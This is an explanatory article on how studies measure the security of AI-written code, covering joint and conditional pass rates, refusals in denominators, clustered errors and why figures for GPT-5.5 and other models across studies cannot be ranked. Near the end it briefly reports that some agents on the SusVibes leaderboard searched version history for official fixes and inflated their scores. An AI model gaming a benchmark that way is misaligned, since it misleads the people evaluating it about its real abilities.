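CodeGuard+ here is Fu and colleagues' method for steering a model towards safer code while it writes. The percentages cover only programs that lost both their flaw and their function, so they don't show how often each method deletes code overall. PromSec also broke 70% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked and raised no alarms, a loss that a score for security alone would not show.

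Tessa and colleagues tested three of these methods on Python tasks whose unit tests check both function and security. The percentages are shares of all the outputs that the team expected to receive:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Did not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passed CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
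| CodeQL's rate ÷ unit test rate | 11.4 | 21.6 | 7.4 |

The claim that scanners overstate security by 7 to 21 times comes from the last row. That gap reflects broken programs as well as flaws the scanners missed.

The paper's abstract states that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs did not work, but the table shows that these are percentages of all expected outputs. Among outputs that passed CodeQL, the share that did not work is probably higher for two of the methods. By the paper's counts, it was at least 44% for SafeCoder, about 50% for SVEN and 59% for PromSec.

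Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter joint rate, the share of programs that passed CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o judge and the unit tests. It is 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These figures can't be right, because they are higher than the shares that passed the unit tests alone. The first two nearly match the shares that GPT-4o judged secure, so the calculation may have left out the other graders.

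The team then reworded the prompts but kept the tasks the same. After one rewording, the share of PromSec's outputs that passed CodeQL rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. Researchers using only CodeQL would have concluded that the rewording did no harm.

### One attempt or several

Many papers on code generation report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs works. Fu and colleagues added two versions for security. For each task, let n be the number of outputs, c the number that work and s the number that work and are secure. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas are:

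- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
- secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)
- secure@k-pass = 1 − C(c − s, k) ÷ C(c, k)

In each formula, the fraction is the chance that all k outputs are failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. The last formula draws only from the working outputs. Researchers calculate a score for each task and then average the scores.

With k = 1, secure-pass@k is the joint rate, and secure@k-pass is the secure share of working programs. With a larger k, the scores rise even though the model hasn't changed. Here is an example with ten outputs for one task, six of which work and two of which are also secure:

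| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| secure-pass@k | 20% | 53% | 78% |
| secure@k-pass | 33% | 80% | 100% |

A large k can be realistic when measuring function, because a programmer can run several versions and keep one that works. For security, somebody would also have to recognise the secure version, which is hard because an insecure program often looks and behaves like a secure one. A secure-pass@5 of 78% is therefore meaningful only for a user who can reliably check for flaws, and the 20% figure is the relevant one for everyone else.

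The choice of k can change which model scores higher. According to Tessa and colleagues' paper, the smallest CodeGen model scored 6.7% on HumanEval pass@1 without SVEN training and 6.0% with it, but on pass@100 it scored 18.6% without the training and 19.3% with it. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* argues that researchers should optimise secure-pass@k, since extra security is of little use if the code stops working. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) still reports the conditional score as well, and there is a good reason to keep both. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, compared several protective methods on CodeGuard+ tasks. These are their results for the model StarCoder2-3B:

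| | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.4% | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| With DeepGuard | 60.0% | 59.5% | 99.2% |

DeepGuard, a method that guides the model as it writes, removed nearly every detected flaw from the working programs but also broke many programs. It appears to have done almost nothing if we look only at the joint rate, and to have succeeded almost completely if we look only at the conditional rate.

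Averaging over tasks raises another problem for the conditional score. Suppose that for one task all ten outputs work and nine are secure, while for another task only one works and it is insecure. The task scores are 90% and 0%, which average 45%, but pooling all the working programs gives 9 of 11, or 82%. If no output works for a task, Fu and colleagues set its conditional score to 0, so a model that fails to write working code gets the same score as one whose working code is all insecure.

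Wang, Das and colleagues give the formula for the task average, but their results match the pooled version. For all 42 combinations of model and method on their main tasks, the conditional score equals the joint rate divided by the share of code that works, apart from rounding. Two papers can therefore report a score with the same name and formula but calculate it differently.

### Partial credit for function

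A joint rate treats a program that fails one test out of ten like a program that fails all ten. Dai and colleagues consider this too strict, because a developer can often fix a nearly complete program with little effort. They proposed the SAFE score, in which each output earns:

security × (e^p − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

Security is 1 if no scanner finds a flaw and 0 otherwise, p is the share of unit tests the program passes, and e is about 2.718. SAFE@k is the average over k outputs. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't automatically rise with k.

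| Unit tests passed | Score if secure | Score if insecure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The exponential gives a half-working program less than half credit. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 48% on SAFE@1, ten points above its joint rate.

Partial credit can bring back some of the problem that the joint rate was meant to solve. If a method deletes the risky part of a program, the remaining code may still pass half the tests, which raises its score from 0 to 0.38. Dai and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on the SecCodePLT+ tasks may be an example. With PromSec, the joint rate fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, while SAFE@1 rose from 10.7% to 12.3%. SAFE@1 alone doesn't show whether PromSec produced more nearly finished programs, as the score is meant to measure, or more programs with the difficult part missing.

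### Refusals, failed compilations and unfinished tests

Before calculating a rate, researchers have to decide what to do with outputs they can't grade. With SVEN, Tessa and colleagues received code for only 79% of the expected outputs. They kept refusals and empty responses in the denominator, which gave a CodeQL pass rate of 66%. Leaving them out would have raised it to 84%, and counting them as secure, to 87%.

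Keeping failures in the denominator makes sense for a joint rate, because a user who gets no code has not received a secure program. It works less well for the insecure share of all outputs, because a model could lower that share just by refusing more often. Leaving refusals out causes a different bias if the model refuses mostly risky tasks, because the remaining tasks are then less risky than the full set.

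The same question applies to programs that fail to compile. In the Rust study by Elsayed and colleagues, the specialised checker flagged 57% of the programs that compiled, but only 13% of all attempts. The 13% looks much better mainly because most attempts did not compile. Only 10% of attempts compiled without being flagged.

Researchers sometimes repair small faults before testing. When Dai and colleagues used CodeGuard+ with CodeLlama and Mistral, most of the programs had indentation errors, which stop Python code from running. They corrected the indentation before running the unit tests. A developer would probably do the same, but the scores therefore apply to the repaired code.

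Security tests can also fail to finish, and these failures aren't random. In Farinha's FastAPI runs, the number of programs that could not be fully assessed rose from 6 to 11 when the agent received the requirements. Stricter programs were more likely to reject the input that an attack needed to start. Counting all the unassessed programs as secure would favour programs that reject legitimate requests, while leaving them out could hide real improvements. Between 25% and 46% of the baseline programs were insecure, compared with 11% to 50% of those written with the requirements, depending on how many of the unassessed programs were insecure. These ranges overlap too much to show which set was safer.

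A model judge may also return no verdict. In the DualGauge test, Farinha counted 14 missing security verdicts as failures in the run with requirements, although 12 of them concerned a single program that had correctly blocked an SQL injection. On two tasks, the judge wrongly passed every security test for code that had not run.

### Repeated outputs are not new tasks

A study with 50 tasks and 20 outputs per task has 1,000 programs, but it provides less information than a study with one program from each of 1,000 tasks, because outputs from the same prompt tend to share the same flaw or defence.

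A standard correction from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of outputs per task, and ρ measures how similar those outputs are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

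If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for 20 outputs per task is 10.5, so the 1,000 programs are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. For a measured flaw rate of 40%, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±3 if the researchers wrongly treated every program as independent. Collecting 100 outputs per task instead of 20 would raise the effective sample size only from 95 to 99, while doubling the number of tasks would raise it to 190.

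*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group of related questions. Another option is to resample the tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size.
2. Keep all the outputs for each task that was drawn.
3. Calculate the rate for the new set.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

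The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way, as Lu and colleagues did. Each group should be large enough to include all the tasks that are similar to one another. With BaxBench, for example, resampling the 28 applications is safer than resampling the individual tasks.

Neither method works well with very few groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual interval formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions are clustered. Many of the security studies described so far fall below both limits.

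Some published intervals cover only part of the uncertainty. Einstein and colleagues collected ten outputs for each of 250 tasks and based their 95% intervals on the counts of flagged and unflagged outputs. These intervals show how precisely they measured the flaw rate on those tasks, but not how much the rate might change on new tasks. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the individual rates because they tested every prompt on the same tasks.

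Tessa and colleagues ran SVEN and SafeCoder only once because repeated runs gave identical outputs. They had fixed the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. A fixed seed lets others reproduce the result, but a different seed could have given a different rate.

Small task sets also limit what a comparison can detect. Wang, Das and colleagues generated 100 programs for each of their main tasks, but there were only 17, so each one accounts for 5.9 percentage points of a rate. DeepGuard's 1.7-point drop in the joint rate is much smaller than that, so it is not evidence of harm. The 29-point drop in working programs is harder to attribute to the small task set.

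Farinha's baseline joint rate of 57% comes from 28 programs, one per application, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 39% to 73%. Farinha estimated that a test of this size had a 14% chance of detecting a true improvement of 12.5 points. The lack of a significant change in the joint rate is therefore weak evidence that the requirements had no effect.

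## Comparing figures from different studies

In 2026, studies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found secure code in 68% of one set of tasks, in 63% of the valid programs in another, and in 24% to 36% of a third set. Whether these results conflict depends on how the researchers arrived at them.

### Six checks

When comparing two rates, it makes sense to check the studies' choices in the order researchers make them, because a serious mismatch in an early choice can't be corrected by later ones. For example, if one study tested database queries and the other tested encryption, a precise margin of error doesn't make their rates comparable.

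| Check | Makes the comparison meaningless | Only loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and settings | Different versions, unless the aim is to compare them | Different reasoning levels or agent tools |
| 2. Tasks | Different weaknesses, or a different share of risky tasks | A few tasks missing from one set |
| 3. Information in the prompt | Only one prompt names the weakness | Different wording, same information |
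| 4. Grader | Different kinds of grader that nobody has compared on the same programs | Two versions of one scanner |
| 5. Denominator | Different denominators and no published counts | Different denominators, but enough counts to recalculate |
| 6. Uncertainty | | Wide or missing intervals |

The flaw rates from two studies can both be correct, but comparing them is meaningless because the difference doesn't show which model or prompt is better.

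Mismatched settings can matter more than the table suggests. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard using SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to open-source projects. GPT-5.5 appears twice:

| Agent tool | Works | Secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.2% | 23.5% | 27% |
| Codex | 61.5% | 20.1% | 33% |

The last column assumes that every solution counted as secure also worked. GPT-5.5 does better in Cursor when the denominator is all tasks, but better in Codex when the denominator is only working solutions. A reader who sees only "GPT-5.5" beside a score can't tell which product was tested.

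Endor Labs describes the benchmark as having 200 tasks. With one attempt at each, every rate would be a multiple of half a percentage point, but the reported rates are not. They are all consistent with a total of 179 tasks, so the company probably left some out. If the missing tasks were not unusually easy or hard, their omission would only make comparisons with other SusVibes results less precise.

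Sometimes researchers can't use the same settings for every model, even within one study. Lu and colleagues set Llama's temperature to 0.4, but they couldn't choose a temperature for GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's interface.

### Three figures for GPT-5.5

| | Veracode | Lu and colleagues | Kabanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 68% | 63% | Between 24% and 36% |
| Tasks | 80 unfinished functions in four languages | 12 Java security functions, each described in three ways | 200 tasks, from short snippets to changes in whole projects |
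| Security advice in the prompt | None | None | None in the main test |
| Grader | Veracode's own scanner | One researcher, with a scanner as a cross-check | A check that the code works and a check for the intended flaw |
| What counts as a success | The scanner does not find the intended flaw | The program has none of 13 kinds of API misuse | The code works and lacks the intended flaw |
| Denominator | Functions that compile | Programs that compile and use the expected API | All answers or working answers, depending on the account |

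The model has the same name in all three, but Lu and colleagues used the version of 23 April 2026 with its reasoning turned off. Across the models it has tested, Veracode reports an average pass rate of 56% for reasoning models and 51% for the rest. The setting may therefore matter, but it probably doesn't explain a 30-point gap.

The studies' figures can't be compared directly because their tasks differ. Veracode's tasks overlap with Lu and colleagues' only in cryptography, which accounts for 20 of Veracode's 80 tasks. Even there, Veracode tests whether the model picks a sound algorithm, while Lu and colleagues also fail a program for containing a hard-coded password. Kabanov's tasks come from two other benchmarks.

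The success criteria differ just as much. Of the three, only Kabanov's requires working code. A function can pass Veracode's test even if its query returns the wrong customer, as long as it builds the query safely. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that it was extremely rare for code to be secure only because it didn't do the job.

The denominators are easier to match. Lu and colleagues collected 1,080 programs, of which 646 were valid and free of detected misuse, so their 63% becomes 60% of all attempts. Veracode's 68% stays the same because everything GPT-5.5 wrote for that test compiled. Even with matching denominators, the two studies count different things as success.

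Uncertainty comes last because an interval can give a false impression of agreement. Veracode's 68% corresponds to 54 of 80 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 77% if the tasks are independent. Lu and colleagues' 63% falls inside that interval, but the interval only shows how much the result might vary on tasks like Veracode's, not on Java programs for certificate checks.

So the three figures can't be ranked. They don't show that GPT-5.5 is better at filling in functions than at Java cryptography, or that Kabanov was stricter than Veracode by some fixed amount. Their average, using 30% for Kabanov, is about 54%, but that rate doesn't apply to any set of tasks.

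Figures from the same study can still be compared, such as Veracode's 68% with the 62% that Claude Opus 4.8 scored on the same 80 tasks, or Lu and colleagues' 63% with Llama's 42%.

A fourth figure, GPT-5.5's score of 66.5 in Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index*, is close to Veracode's 68% but does not confirm it, because the index is not a percentage of secure programs. Sixteen models each built the same expense-management application ten times in each of 11 frameworks. The scores are relative to the whole group, so GPT-5.5's could change if another model were added.

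The two rankings also differ. GPT-5.5 led Veracode's July table but came seventh in the index, behind models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5 Mini came last in the index with 21.6, although it had scored 72% on Veracode's test in 2025, four points more than GPT-5.5 scored later.

### Kabanov's study

Ilya Kabanov, founder of the independent research lab The Weather Report, was previously a senior manager for cloud AI safety and security at Google, according to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*. The study, summarised in Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from CyberSecEval and SusVibes. Each SusVibes task recreates a situation in which programmers once introduced a real vulnerability.

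The models wrote working code in 83% to 95% of cases. The security result is less clear because the two published summaries describe it differently. Lagonsin reports that 24% to 36% of all answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw, while Checkmarx writes that 24% to 36% of the working code was secure.

| If 24% to 36% is a share of | Secure and working, out of all answers | Secure, out of working answers |
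|---|---|---|
| All answers | 24–36% | 25–43% |
| Working answers | 20–34% | 24–36% |

The second and third columns show the widest possible ranges because neither summary shows which two rates belong to the same model. The main finding, that most of the working code still had the flaw the task was designed to expose, holds throughout these ranges. But the uncertainty could reverse a comparison with another study whose result was only a few points away.

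Kabanov also tried several ways to improve the results:

- A general reminder to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks.
- Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.
- Asking for a threat model first, meaning an analysis of how someone might attack the program, raised the share of secure, working answers to 43–49%.
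- Adding a separate security review after the threat model raised it to 47–56%, at four to five times the computing cost.

In several cases Kabanov examined, a model named the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code. This suggests that missing knowledge does not explain all the failures, though the summaries do not include a count of such cases.

The first two results also show how far an effect measured in one study carries over to another. Differences within a study are usually more comparable across studies than the rates themselves, because the tasks and the grader stay the same within each study. But when Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code and reran four of their six models, also on tasks built from real vulnerabilities, the share of secure, working code rose by 16 to 21 percentage points for three of the four. Different models or tasks could explain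 this. High reasoning effort doesn't always break code either. Wu and colleagues ran at least five of their six models at the highest setting, and all six completed most of the tasks.

Checkmarx, which initiated and paid for Kabanov's study, sells tools that look for security flaws, so the conclusion that AI-written code still needs review suits its business. Checkmarx states that The Weather Report kept full control over the models, benchmarks, analysis and conclusions.

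#### The comparison with older models

Lagonsin reports that an earlier generation of models solved 44% to 61% of tasks correctly and that current models solve 83% to 95%, but that security has not improved as much. The comparison between generations relies on CyberSecEval, which its developers ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

Studies that use the same benchmark draw their tasks from the same source and target the same intended flaws, which makes them much easier to compare than unrelated studies. They can still differ in other ways, including which tasks they use. CyberSecEval alone has 1,916 tasks per format, so 200 tasks across two benchmarks can only be a sample. If the older results cover the full set, the comparison depends on that sample being typical.

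The check for working code must also have changed, at least for CyberSecEval. In 2023, CyberSecEval measured quality by how closely an answer resembled the original code, without running the answer. The 44% to 61% figure therefore can't come from those results. It may come from SusVibes, in which case better agent tools could explain part of the gain.

The claim that security has lagged also depends on whether the secure share is calculated from working code or from all generated code. Suppose that 30% of working code was secure in both generations of models. If the share of code that worked rose from 50% to 90%, the share that was both working and secure would rise from 15% to 27%. Users would receive secure, working code almost twice as often, although the models had become no better at avoiding flaws.

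Lagonsin finds it notable that models reproduced vulnerabilities that were public before the models were trained. The models may have failed to apply what they knew, but they may also have memorised the flawed code. Memorisation is more likely for the new models than it was for GPT-4 because CyberSecEval is now older.

### Do studies agree on 40% to 45%?

Articles about AI-written code often present studies as agreeing with each other. For example, The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) states that researchers at New York University, Stanford and the company Veracode each found a known vulnerability in roughly 40% to 45% of AI-generated code.

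In the NYU study, Pearce and colleagues measured a flaw rate of about 40% for Copilot. Veracode's first report gave a failure rate of 45%. Both studies used tasks designed to allow a particular flaw and checked only for that flaw, but they differed in nearly every other respect. Pearce and colleagues tested one product from 2021 on 18 software weaknesses plus a set of hardware tasks, and graded partly by hand. Veracode averaged the results of more than 100 models on four weaknesses and used its own scanner.

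The two studies have similar averages but different rates for individual weaknesses. For cross-site scripting, 19% of the programs in Pearce and colleagues' study were insecure, while models failed 86% of Veracode's tasks in July 2025. If both studies had measured a stable property of AI-written code, their rates for the same weakness should have been at least roughly similar. Their averages are close because each combines high and low rates in proportions the researchers chose.

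The Stanford study (Perry and colleagues, 2023) does not belong in the list because it measured a difference between two groups of people, not the share of AI-generated code that is vulnerable. As *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes, 47 participants, some with an AI assistant and some without, completed five short security-related tasks. Those with the assistant often wrote less secure code. They could accept, change or ignore its suggestions, so their finished programs reflect both the person and the model.

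Perry and colleagues' finding bears on a different question, whether giving people an assistant makes their work less secure. Results from other user studies differ. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Sandoval and colleagues in which assistants slightly improved how well novices' code worked without harming its security. In the 2026 experiment by Jost and colleagues with 159 developers, described earlier, the groups with and without AI did not differ significantly in security.

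These studies used different assistants, tasks and participants, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. A 2022 assistant may have made beginners careless with encryption, while a newer one helps developers store passwords properly.

### Comparing models with people

A flaw rate for AI-written code doesn't show whether people would have done better. If a model fails 40% of a set of tasks, experienced developers might fail 10% of them or 60%.

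Egli and Balebako describe how to fairly compare code written by people with code written by models. Both should get the same instructions and security requirements, and their code should run in the same environment with the same libraries. Researchers should match the model to people with a suitable level of experience, and test whether the code works before assessing its security. Egli and Balebako call such a comparison "species-fair", a term they borrow from research comparing human and machine vision.

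Earlier comparisons often failed to meet at least one of these conditions. In one study, a single programmer wrote all the human code for 72 tasks, so the human baseline reflected one person's habits. In others, the models received examples or extra training that the human programmers did not.

Identical instructions can also be unfair in practice. Egli and Balebako gave 13 Python exercises to five OpenAI models, 60 times each. Some models returned the answer to an exercise instead of a program that computes it, a misunderstanding a person would probably avoid. Of 3,900 planned samples, 2,615 (67%) gave the correct result. The human solutions were all correct, but only because the researchers had taken them from published reference answers and high-ranking entries in a programming contest.

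In Egli and Balebako's pilot study, the scanner found too few security problems to settle whether people or models wrote safer code. The problems seemed to depend more on the exercise than on which model wrote the code, and some seemed to occur in the human solutions too. Egli and Balebako also suspect that the samples in existing studies are too small.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, avoided that problem by using 787,562 pairs of Python, Java and C functions. They took human-written functions from more than 34,000 open-source repositories and gave each function's docstring, a short description of what it does, to models from the GPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families. They then checked the human and AI versions with Semgrep.

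In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and the findings were more severe. In C, the human code had more high-severity findings, mainly about memory safety. A study of only Python would therefore have supported the opposite conclusion from a study of only C.

Pairing each human-written function with a model-written one removes one large source of bias, because both are meant to do the same job. But Egli and Balebako object that a docstring gives the model a different task from the human's. The programmer knew the rest of the project, including where the data came from, and may have had years to correct mistakes. Egli and Balebako were criticizing an earlier version of this research, but the new study uses the same design.

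The models' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones, which also complicates the comparison. If both versions have the same number of findings, the AI version has about twice as many per line. In C, shorter functions may have fewer places for a memory error, so the models' better result there doesn't necessarily mean that they handle memory more carefully.

Improta and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a benchmark they built from this material, and Semgrep reported a security problem in about a third of the results. That figure can't be compared with the figure for human-written code in the main study, because they chose the benchmark tasks for being prone to problems.

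Some ratios comparing AI-generated code with human code have no clear source. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) repeats a claim that AI-generated code has about 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, and credits it to "secondary analyses citing Veracode data". The ratio can't have come from Veracode's benchmark alone, because the benchmark contains no human-written answers and measures the share of tasks failed, not the number of vulnerabilities in a given amount of code.

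### What reviews of the research found

Reviewers who try to combine these studies face the same mismatches. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) examined 24 studies covering security and other aspects of quality. The studies reported both improvements and risks, and identified prompt design, task specification and developers' expertise as important influences. But they differed in datasets, methods and measures, and Garousi and colleagues call the evidence fragmented. They looked for patterns across the studies instead of pooling the results statistically, which was sensible given these differences.

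Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a short paper about the "iceberg of pitfalls" in this field, focus on methods that try to make models write safer code. They list how the developers of four of them measured security:

| Method | Security tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 60 scenarios | CodeQL |
| SafeCoder | 60 scenarios | CodeQL |
| PromSec | Private sets based on Pearce and colleagues' tasks and MITRE's documentation | Bandit for Python, SpotBugs for Java |
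| CodeGuard+ | 91 modified prompts from Pearce and colleagues and from SecurityEval | CodeQL and Sonar |

Tessa and colleagues correctly conclude that a security rate of 80% for SVEN does not mean the same as 80% for PromSec, since both the tasks and the graders differ. Some pairs are easier to compare. SVEN and SafeCoder, for example, used the same scanner, so a reader could start by checking how far their scenarios overlap.

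One example from the paper shows how the choice of grader alone can change a result. SVEN produced a function that takes a login token from a request and converts it into a Python object using a method that can run code hidden in the token. Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged a vulnerability. CodeQL reported none because, according to the paper, it lost track of the data in the error-handling code.

Even this paper opens by citing a combined range from an earlier paper: models produce vulnerable code in 33% to 45% of generation tasks, and up to 70% for specific languages. The range appears without the tasks, graders or denominators behind it, so the warning about 80% applies to it too.

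### Running the models again

The most reliable way to compare models is to run them all on the same tasks with the same prompts and grader. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced an open code model, reran Pearce and colleagues' scenarios on four models, with 25 completions per scenario. It used only the 40 of the 54 main scenarios that had an automated test, presumably leaving out the 14 that Pearce and colleagues had marked by hand. The four models can therefore be compared with each other, but less reliably with the 40% figure from the original study.

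Rates of insecure code can be hard to compare when they count only valid programs. InCoder had a slightly lower rate than the other models, but it also wrote fewer valid programs, which may explain the lower rate. If a model writes valid code only for the easier tasks, its rate covers an easier set of tasks than another model's.

Wu and colleagues also compared their six models on the 271 of 450 tasks for which all six wrote working code, so that every model would have the same denominator. However, these shared tasks are probably easier than the rest, and adding a weak model to the study would shrink the set. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which set of tasks a comparison uses.

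Their results also show why rankings are safer to compare than rates. For 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six models wrote code that was both working and secure, and all six did so for 19. On average, the models succeeded on about 21% of tasks. Dropping the 252 tasks that no model solved would raise that average to 48%, with the same code and the same ranking of models.

Running two methods on the same tasks also reveals changes that separate totals don't show. *SoK* (2026), a review that reran existing methods on two benchmarks, compares the results task by task. With one security prompt, six tasks that had failed the functional tests passed, and nine that had passed failed. The totals would show only a net loss of three tasks, although 15 results changed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 61% of the time, so it is not evidence that the prompt breaks code.

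A common protocol also has drawbacks. If the shared grader misses a type of flaw, every result will miss it too, and developers can train their models for a popular benchmark. Endor Labs also reports that some newer agents searched the projects' version history for the official fix, which inflated their scores until the company added a check for it. Another team could use the same SusVibes tasks without such a check and get higher scores from the same agents.

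Checkmarx's summary of Kabanov's study calls for a maintained benchmark instead of more one-off tests. Maintenance would help with faulty tests and shortcuts, but each correction makes new scores less comparable with old ones unless somebody runs the earlier models again. That is not always possible, because companies withdraw old models. The 2021 Copilot preview is gone, but Pearce and colleagues kept the programs it generated, so researchers could still grade them with a newer tool. Using the same tool as a current study would remove differences in grading, but not in tasks or prompts.
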